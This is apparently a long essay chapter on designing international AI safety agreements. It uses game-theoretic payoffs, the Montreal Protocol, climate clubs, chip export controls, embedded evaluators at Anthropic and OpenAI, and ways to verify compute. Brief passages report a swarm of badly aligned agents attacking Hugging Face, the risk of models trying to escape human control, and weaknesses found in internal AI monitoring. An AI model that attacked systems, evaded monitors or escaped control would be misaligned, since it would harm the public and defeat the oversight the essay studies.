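One remedy is a minimum participation clause, under which an agreement binds no one until enough parties have joined. If the ten developers set the threshold at ten, each can sign safely because it has no obligations until the other nine have signed too. The clause also deters leaving. A developer that leaves the full coalition ends the agreement, so its payoff drops from 11 to 0 instead of rising to 13.5, as it would without the clause.

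This assumes that the other nine would drop the deal. They would each get 9.5 by carrying on without the leaver and nothing by giving up, so they would be tempted to renegotiate. However, the threat can work even if they might not carry it out. A developer gains by leaving only if the chance that the others carry on is above about 81 per cent, so a one-in-five chance of collapse is enough to keep every developer in.

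The threat is most credible if the remaining members would lose nothing by carrying it out, as in an assurance game, where the safeguard protects nobody until everyone has it. Harstad describes another threat that members might be willing to carry out. If some countries stay out, the members may prefer a short agreement, hoping to sign a larger one later. In his model, short agreements discourage investment in clean technology, because a country that has already invested gets worse terms in the next round of talks. The prospect of a short agreement makes free riding less attractive, so more countries join at the start.

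A threshold of ten also gives every developer a veto, which the least willing can use to demand weaker terms, as Underdal's law predicts. A threshold of eight avoids this but leaves open who gets to stay out, which matters because each of the two outsiders would receive 12 and each member 8. In the experiments reported in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, players voted on the threshold themselves. The threshold was highly effective when the best result required everyone to join. When it required only some players to join, players often deliberately blocked coalitions that would have been profitable, perhaps because they thought it unfair that others would free-ride.

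### Penalising those who stay out

A developer gains 2.5 by staying out, so any penalty on outsiders above 2.5 makes joining the better choice. The table shows what a developer gets if the other nine have joined.

| Terms of the agreement | If it stays | If it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No clause and no penalty | 11 | 13.5 |
| All ten must join, and the others drop the deal | 11 | 0 |
| All ten must join, but the others carry on anyway | 11 | 13.5 |
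| Outsiders pay a penalty of 3 | 11 | 10.5 |

With no authority to collect a fine, the members have to impose the penalty themselves, usually by restricting trade. The size of the penalty then depends on the number of members. Suppose each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5. Three members can impose a penalty of only 1.5, which is too little to bring anyone in. Six can impose a penalty of 3, which is enough to bring in the other four developers. Barrett points out that sanctions can thus make joining a treaty a coordination problem, even if the underlying problem is a prisoner's dilemma. If a participation clause says the agreement binds nobody until six have joined, no developer risks being one of a few members whose penalties are too weak to bring in others.

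Refusing to trade with outsiders also hurts the coalition's members, so outsiders may not believe the members will do it. Suppose that excluding an outsider costs each member 0.3 in lost business. If the outsider's cheaper, unprotected product would otherwise take business worth 0.5 from each member, exclusion leaves each member 0.2 better off. Barrett calls the shift of business to outsiders "trade leakage". This leakage undermines countries that act alone, but it also gives coalition members a selfish reason to carry out their threat.

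Barrett argues that an agreement able to deter countries from staying out will also deter members from breaking its rules, without stronger penalties. The worst a member can do is behave like an outsider, and smaller breaches need only smaller penalties. Harstad thinks compliance can be harder to secure than participation, because a country that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. Harstad's point seems more important for AI, since a developer might train a model in secret for months. A penalty for staying out is then of little use without a way to check that members comply.

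### Coalitions in the laboratory

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested this theory on 500 students, with 100 playing under each set of rules. The students played in groups of ten for ten paid rounds. In each round, every player chose how much to contribute to a public good, from 0 to 100, and each extra unit cost the contributor more than the last. A purely selfish player would have contributed 5, but the group would have done best if everyone had contributed 50.

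| Rules | Average number of members | Average contribution, all players |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition; everyone contributes freely | – | 12.3 |
| Members contribute what is best for the coalition | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Members contribute half of that | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Members propose minimums, and the smallest binds them | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| All ten propose minimums, and the smallest binds them | 10 (compulsory) | 22.1 |

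The prediction of three members was close. But the theory also predicted that halving the requirement would attract six members, and membership did not rise. This is evidence against the idea that a treaty can win wide membership just by asking for less.

Binding all members to the smallest proposal produced the highest contributions, although it might seem likely to lead to a lowest common denominator outcome. Players could safely propose a high minimum because they had to honour it only if every other member proposed at least as much. Members also knew how many players had joined before they made their proposals, so they could propose less if there were many free riders. However, larger coalitions tended to fall further short of the level that would have been best for them. When all ten players joined, some groups gradually reached that level, while in others a few players kept proposing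 low minimums.

The players' identical interests probably helped. A party like E in the five-party example, which wants to spend only 5 per cent on safety, would propose 5 per cent and keep the common minimum at that level. Dannenberg and colleagues warn that differences in wealth, costs and benefits could make a common minimum harder to agree. The later journal version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), is more pessimistic about the theory's implications, emphasising that voluntary coalitions did worse than groups in which everyone had to take part. Changing the voting rule may not help much either. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compared unanimity with simple and qualified majorities inside a coalition. It found that the rule affected how many joined and how much they contributed, but made no significant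 difference to overall welfare.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, examined what negotiators should bargain over. According to *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, which describes their design, four players in unequal positions negotiated a binding contract over a computer network. The players never met, climate change was never mentioned, and their earnings depended on their decisions. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, as countries did for the Paris Agreement of 2015. Others negotiated a complex set of common commitments, as in Kyoto, and a third set negotiated one minimum contribution that applied to everyone. The uniform minimum produced substantially more cooperation than either alternative.

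The ten-developer example suggests one reason. A developer that offers to adopt the safeguard alone gives up 4 and gets back 1.5. If it successfully argues for a rule that all ten adopt the safeguard, it also gives up 4 but gets back 15. It therefore has much more reason to be ambitious about a common rule than about its own pledge.

Two things limit how far this finding applies to AI negotiations. First, the contracts in the experiment were binding, so the players did not have to worry about anyone leaving or cheating. Second, a minimum carbon price is a natural candidate for a uniform climate commitment, but AI has no equally good single number. A fixed share of computing power for safety research is easy to state, but a developer could label ordinary product work as safety research. A minimum testing period before release is easier to check, though weeks of poor testing achieve little.

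### How the ozone treaty combined these devices

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, combined a participation threshold with trade penalties and payments. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries had ratified it, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Because of the consumption requirement, a group of small states couldn't bring the treaty into force by themselves, and the first members would make up a large market. The threshold was also low enough that no single country could block the treaty, which took effect in January 1989.

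Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year, and later had to stop exporting to them. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring countries from staying out. The threat also helped to enforce the rules among members. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties signalled that they would restrict its trade, and this worked. The treaty also raised the possibility of a ban on goods made with the chemicals, such as electronics, but the parties never needed it, consistent with Barrett's observation that a sanction that works well never has to be used.

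Poorer countries had used only small amounts of the chemicals and had more pressing problems, so penalties alone would have been harsh on them. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to pay their costs. Barrett considers sanctions acceptable against free riders, but not against a country with no interest in what the treaty protects. Compensation removes that difficulty, because a country has little excuse for staying out once others have covered its costs. The main difficulty then was making rich countries keep paying.

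The treaty could also become stricter without everyone's consent. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind even the countries that voted against them. Since 1990 that majority has had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it. The original treaty would have roughly halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of chemicals it covered, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties decided to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the richer countries' deadline forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty.

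### Climate clubs, and how AI differs from ozone

Barrett doubted that trade sanctions could do the same for climate change. Making almost anything causes emissions, and customs officers can't work out how much came from making each imported product. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a cruder penalty that avoids this calculation. Members of a "climate club" would apply a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on everything they imported from non-members.

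Nordhaus simulated such a club with 15 countries and regions. Without a tariff, no club that made substantial emissions cuts was stable. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent brought nearly everyone in. At $100 a ton, even a 10 per cent tariff did not produce wide membership. The more a club asks of its members, the larger the penalty it needs, just as the ten developers would need a penalty above 2.5 if the safeguard cost more than 4.

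AI is a harder case than ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to the United States than it would cost, even if no other country did the same. Chemical companies could also develop and sell substitutes, but an AI developer has no substitute for a more capable model. Governments also see AI, unlike refrigerants, as a source of military strength. Finally, inspectors can seize CFCs at a port, whereas a customer can use a foreign AI model over the internet.

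Leakage is a problem for AI standards, as it was for the Montreal Protocol. If careful countries restrain their developers, customers can switch to less careful suppliers abroad, which gives the careful countries a commercial reason to keep those suppliers out of their markets. The same incentive made the protocol's trade threat credible, but it is weaker for AI because the members' own businesses would want the cheaper or more capable foreign model.

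### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues applied this approach to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an international body that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's rules and enforcement met agreed standards. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if AI was used in their production. They could also refuse to export AI chips and other specialised inputs to those countries. Civil aviation has similar arrangements. American regulators assess whether a foreign government supervises its airlines properly, and can limit those airlines' flights to the United States if it does not.

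Certifying countries has an advantage over product rules such as the EU's, which barely cover models that a company uses only internally. A certified country would have to supervise its developers' internal work too, or lose access to other countries' markets for all its AI-related exports. Other exporters in that country would then have a reason to press for better supervision. But because the penalty is so broad, members might hesitate to impose it on a large country whose regulator had failed to control one developer.

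Tracing AI through supply chains would be about as difficult as tracing emissions. By late 2026, so many firms used AI that a ban on goods made with it could cover most of what a modern economy exports. A club would probably have to limit the ban to AI services, or follow Nordhaus and charge a modest tariff on all imports from outsiders. Either might conflict with world trade rules against discrimination. Barrett thought the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions might too, although no country had challenged them.

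Such a club would also have to include enough of the world's market. If the EU and a few allies started one without the United States or China, the largest developers would lose some customers but keep their home markets. As in the calculation for the six developers, the penalty for staying outside a club below a certain size is too small to be worth avoiding.

### Chip controls as a lever

Withholding advanced chips may be the most powerful penalty available, since few companies can make them and developers need many of them. The United States already restricts their sale to China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200, from the company's second tier of AI chips, was the most advanced that Chinese buyers could get with a licence. In November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted chips in overseas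 data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

Losing access to these chips could hurt a country more than staying out of an agreement benefits it. But the penalty can encourage a country to join only if joining ends it. If only outsiders lose 3, joining is better by 0.5. If members lose 3 too, staying out is better by 2.5, as it was without the penalty. American controls currently work in the second way. China can't escape them by adopting stricter safety rules, because the controls are meant to preserve an American lead.

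Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". There is a case for doing both, because a longer lead gives American developers more time for safety work, and a government that fears falling far behind may be more willing to negotiate. But the United States can't offer to relax a control as a reward for joining if it will never relax it. It could keep the existing controls and make only future steps conditional on China joining, for example by promising not to tighten the controls further, or by supplying chips to data centres under joint inspection. China would have to believe the promise, and American officials would have to accept that some of the chips might help Chinese developers catch up.

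### Treaty drafts and talks between the two largest powers

Researchers have drafted stronger agreements than any government has proposed. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power used to train any one model, ban some kinds of AI research, and track AI chips to check that members complied. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, recommended a less restrictive treaty. Developers would have to undergo audits to train models above a threshold of computing power, and a network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk became unacceptable.

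The first draft depends on both the United States and China joining, and it acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. An AI treaty could follow the model of Montreal's threshold and take effect once it covered a set share of the world's advanced computing power. If the United States and its allies could reach that share alone, the treaty would bind them but not China, which American legislators would be unlikely to accept. But if reaching it required both powers, either could block the treaty.

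The two governments' own talks in 2026 dealt with more modest steps. Before their September summit in Washington, an analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* expected them to start with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit led to plans for a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But a week after Bessent's speech, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes,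 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that chips and export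 controls remained in dispute.

None of these steps requires either country to slow its AI programme, so they are shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense. They could still help if the two governments are in an assurance game. A working alert channel would give each government some evidence of how the other handles a dangerous model, and so of whether the other's restraint is genuine. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the channel might help them contain an accident but would not change what either gains by racing.

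Countries can sometimes sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating if others do. Barrett explains that when countries are free to renegotiate, this threat may no longer sustain full cooperation among three or more, but renegotiation doesn't cause this problem between two. In theory, the United States and China could therefore have a better chance of keeping a deal between themselves than a large group of countries would, provided that each could see what the other was doing and no third country was close behind.

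### Rival blocs and cartels of states

Exclusion can speed up the programmes it is supposed to restrain. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, American controls will lose most of their force. Suppose a penalty of 3 a year leads an outsider to spend 10 on its own supplies, which reduces the penalty to 1 a year. The outsider recovers its investment in five years, and the remaining penalty is less than the 2.5 it gains by staying out.

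It is hard to say how much of China's effort is a response to the controls. The Chinese government had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal by 2015, seven years before the United States introduced broad controls on AI chips. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips that were worse than Nvidia's, which gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. This is an argument for offering outsiders a way to join early, while the penalty still matters to them.

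Outsiders can also form their own club. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. On climate change, VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues for negotiating among the twenty or so largest emitters, and finds that emissions would still fall if the talks broke down into two or three competing treaties. Competing treaties can work because every ton of carbon avoided helps, whoever avoids it. Two AI blocs with separate safety rules might likewise reduce everyday misuse. But the blocs could also race each other, and where the overall risk depends on the least careful developer, a strict bloc gains little protection if the other is lax.

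A small club may also look like a cartel of states that limits competition in the name of safety. Blomquist and colleagues warn that restrictions on exporting AI technology could divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots", and that cooperation on safety may shrink to a few decision-makers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 drew the same complaint, because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and asked everyone else to give them up. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. But most countries did join, partly because they did not want their neighbours to have them.

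A club is easier to justify if any country that meets the standard can join, and if the founders accept the limits they impose on others. An agreement that stopped newcomers from training frontier models while its founders carried on would fail the second test, even if it made the world safer. Barrett's distinction between free riders and countries with no stake in a treaty also applies here. A country that only uses AI, and has no developer capable of building a dangerous model, adds little to the risk, so cutting off its chips would punish it without protecting anyone. An AI club could instead offer such countries computing power and access to well-tested models in return for joining, much as the ozone fund paid for substitutes. The founders would have to provide these benefits for years, and no treaty could force them to do so.

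## Monitoring and penalties: making a common standard hold

A developer can also join an agreement and then cheat. If one of the ten developers promises to adopt the safeguard but quietly drops it, the developer gets the same 13.5 as an open free rider as long as nobody notices.

### How large a penalty has to be

Cheating doesn't pay, on average, if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

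In the ten-developer example, a developer gains 2.5 by cheating. A fine of 3 deters cheating only if the regulator catches more than five cheats in six. If it catches one in four, the penalty has to be above 10.

In theory, as the economist Gary Becker argued in 1968, a huge fine that regulators rarely impose deters as well as a small one that they always impose, and it costs less to administer. In practice, a developer can't pay a fine larger than it is worth. Criminologists have also generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, although companies may be more calculating than individuals.

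Monitors can also wrongly penalise a developer that keeps the safeguard. If the chance of this is 5 per cent, the developer benefits less from complying, and the penalty for cheating has to exceed 2.5 ÷ (0.25 − 0.05), or 12.5.

### Slow detection in a fast race

Developers that expect to deal with each other for years can do without a regulator, because the other nine can threaten to abandon the safeguard if one of them cheats. How well this threat works depends on how soon they notice the cheating. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that the contest continues, meaning nobody has gained a decisive lead. The table shows what a developer can expect to earn in total.

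| Developer's conduct | 50% chance of continuing each year | 25% chance of continuing each year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the safeguard | 22.0 | 14.7 |
| Cheats, and rivals notice after one year | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Cheats, and rivals notice after two years | 20.3 | 16.9 |
| Cheats, and rivals notice after three years | 23.6 | 17.7 |

In the slower contest, rivals have two years to discover the cheating before it becomes profitable, but in the faster contest they have only one year. In general, the chance that the contest is still open when rivals notice must be greater than 2.5 ÷ 13.5, or about 19 per cent.

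Some people in the industry think there is very little time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. If that is even roughly right, a yearly audit could come too late.

The threat also serves the public poorly, since nine careful developers would punish one careless developer by becoming careless themselves. A penalty that falls only on the developer that cheats avoids this, but someone needs the authority to impose it.

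### Fines against revenue

New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Three per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, which the company would take in over about 11 days.

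Suppose that skipping a test would let a developer of this size release a model a few weeks early and gain $200 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, only a penalty above $800 million would deter it. New York's fine for a first violation would be too small even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine would be large enough, but only if the developer expected regulators to impose a large share of it. If it expected them to impose a tenth, skipping the test would cost it $50 million on average and still be profitable.

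Losing access to a market can cost a company more than a fine. If a fifth of that $17 billion came from the EU, losing access for one quarter would cost $3.4 billion. European regulators might hesitate, though, because their own businesses would lose the product too.

Courts can add to the cost through liability. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability alone is enough. Mowshowitz agrees that it isn't, because the incentives don't line up. One reason is that a company worth $1 trillion that risks $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it.

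Damage to a company's reputation may be the quickest penalty, since customers can leave without waiting for a court. But customers, like courts and regulators, can only react to violations that someone has discovered.

### What Ostrom found, and where AI differs

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined how communities had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water, some of them for centuries. The successful communities had very different rules but shared several features. Their monitors were users of the resource or answered to them, and sanctions started small and rose with the seriousness of the offence and the number of earlier offences. In some Japanese villages, detectives patrolled the common land and could demand cash and sake from people they caught breaking the rules.

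Ostrom argued that such light penalties worked, despite the deterrence condition, because many people will keep a rule as long as they believe that most others do. A small fine reminds an offender that others are watching and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. The villagers' situation was therefore closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring also often took little effort, because a farmer waiting for a turn at the irrigation water has good reason to watch the farmer whose turn is ending.

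A 2010 review of 91 studies by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás found good support for Ostrom's list of features. Global AI development lacks several of them:

- **Clear boundaries.** A community knows who may graze cattle on its land. Any company with enough chips and talent can begin training frontier models, and anyone can download openly released weights.
- **Rules made by the people they affect.** Developers and governments write the rules for AI, and most of those at risk have no part in it.
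- **Monitoring that costs little.** A neighbour can count cattle, but a rival can't see a training run.
- **Room for a first offence.** Graduated sanctions assume that an early violation does limited harm. A small fine is little use if the first violation is a catastrophe.

Ostrom and four colleagues were cautious about applying these lessons to the whole planet. In a 1999 article in *Science*, they listed obstacles including accelerating change, the need for unanimous agreement between states, and having only one globe to experiment on.

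The half-dozen leading American developers are a more promising group because they are few and share a government that could back up their rules. Graduated sanctions could also suit their lesser failings, with a warning for a late incident report and suspension of a model for concealing an incident. Their main difficulty is that they can't see what happens inside each other's companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

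Embedded evaluators are meant to solve that difficulty. Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may arise while only the developer uses a model, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use.

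Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would report incidents, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. He considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked developers to use several evaluators with different expertise, not to tie payment to the findings, and to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees. They also wanted evaluators to control what they publish, with only temporary redactions, made for specific reasons, and to be protected against retaliation, including through funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

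Anthropic was the first to begin. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reports that the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic could require some redactions.

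METR's first large study at Anthropic shows the uses and limits of access to a company's internal data and staff. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. The team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

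Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions, as the agreement allowed. Readers therefore know evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it showed.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Evaluators eager to please the company would probably have left that out, which is some reason to trust the review.

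OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

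The assessors' accounts support much of the criticism. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal tests, which it says is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can report which requests the company refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

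Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

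Even with better access, evaluators would still need reliable ways to measure risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has run ahead of the science, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An evaluator can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether its monitors were switched on. It is much harder to determine whether the model is safe, so a standard that depends on that judgment will be harder to enforce.

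### What resident bank examiners have achieved

Amodei points to banking as a precedent. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round, with access to internal records and staff. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) tests whether closer supervision helps by comparing the biggest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more attention, with similar banks in districts that have larger ones. The closely supervised banks made lower-risk loans and had less volatile earnings, without growing more slowly or earning less.

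But examiners can find a problem without getting it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. The expected penalty had been low even though detection was likely.

Examiners may also come to see things as the bank does, a problem known as capture. A 2009 review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a finance professor, found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they oversaw. In 2012, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs. She said it was because she had refused to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and her lawsuit failed.

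Regulators can be lenient without being corrupt. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) studied state-chartered banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting. Federal examiners downgraded the banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. The study traced much of the gap to state examiners' concern for the local economy, and found no support for the theory that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. A government that wants its AI developers to lead the world could be lenient for much the same reason.

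Unlike embedded AI evaluators, bank examiners are also backed by a regulator with legal power to restrict the bank. Evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI with the companies' permission. They can publish, within limits, and in OpenAI's case take a dispute to a board committee, but they can't order a company to stop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Amodei's proposed law would at least require companies to give evaluators access.

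### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator's chance of discovering a violation depends heavily on employees being willing to talk. In early October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

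The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, and he objected that "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email, using access it had given her for recruiting and then failed to remove when she asked. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct in handling information, and did not link the dismissals to METR. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

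Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right, because the company has not published its evidence. A company has to protect its secrets, and working on safety doesn't exempt an employee from discipline for mishandling them. But the three also wrote in a joint letter that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. That could be true either way, because an employee who doesn't know what, if anything, Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe.

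How frankly employees speak could have a large effect on deterrence. Suppose the gain from cheating is 2.5. If frank employees raise the chance of detection from a quarter to a half, the penalty needed to deter cheating falls from 10 to 5. If frightened employees lower the chance to a tenth, the penalty needed rises to 25.

The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting auditors' access. OpenAI did not end that work, and named METR among its assessors in November. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, found several new weaknesses. Access in the November programme was limited, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

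The case exposes a gap in the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, which call for candid one-on-one conversations with staff but ask for protection from retaliation only for the evaluators, not for the staff who talk to them. California's law protects some whistleblowers, but evaluators get much of what they need from ordinary conversation about how things work, which nobody would think of as whistleblowing. A written rule on what staff may discuss with evaluators, and an independent body to hear disputes in confidence, would help both sides.

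### Paying auditors to look hard

Even an auditor with full access needs a reason to use it. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2023) models a market in which private regulators check AI companies and the government decides how to reward the regulators. The government can pay them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, or it can pay every regulator and take the money back from those it discovers missed unsafe conduct. The paper calls the second approach a vigilant incentive.

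Paying auditors a bounty for finding violations can backfire, because companies learn how thorough their auditor is. In a hypothetical example, a thorough audit costs the auditor 2 more than a careless one, the bounty is 10, and companies behave safely only if their auditor is thorough. A thorough auditor finds no violations because the company behaves safely, and so loses 2. A careless auditor also finds none, but loses nothing. Auditors therefore become careless, and companies become unsafe.

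Under the vigilant incentive, the thorough auditor keeps the 10 and ends up with 8. If the government discovers half of all missed violations, the careless auditor can expect only 5. The thorough auditor earns more as long as the government discovers more than a fifth of missed violations, so the government needs some ability to check for itself. Bounties could still be useful at first, when unsafe conduct is common.

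A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the general idea. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some factories to receive a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund and whose readings were checked in follow-up visits. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

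AI evaluators don't yet work under this arrangement. By refusing payment, Transluce removes one temptation, but OpenAI still chose its assessors and decides whether to invite them back. A government or an industry fund could assign evaluators instead. Somebody would also have to recheck their work, which is much harder than assessing a smokestack, and few people outside the leading developers and evaluators have the skills to do it.

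### What one state can verify about another

A government can require companies on its own territory to admit inspectors, but it needs a rival state's permission to inspect that state's developers. It can still learn a good deal from outside, because training a large model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to the company. A data centre with 100,000 chips would therefore draw up to about 128 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. That is hard to hide from satellites or from anyone watching the power grid, but a thousand chips would need only about 1.3 megawatts and could sit in an ordinary commercial building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites Nvidia's specifications and a US intelligence primer on detecting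 things by their physical traces.

Knowing where AI chips are doesn't reveal how they are being used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists distinguishing one use from another as one of the main difficulties when the operator is trying to deceive the inspector. A state could claim that a cluster was answering users' questions when it was actually training a new model. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over several sites, which makes each site less conspicuous.

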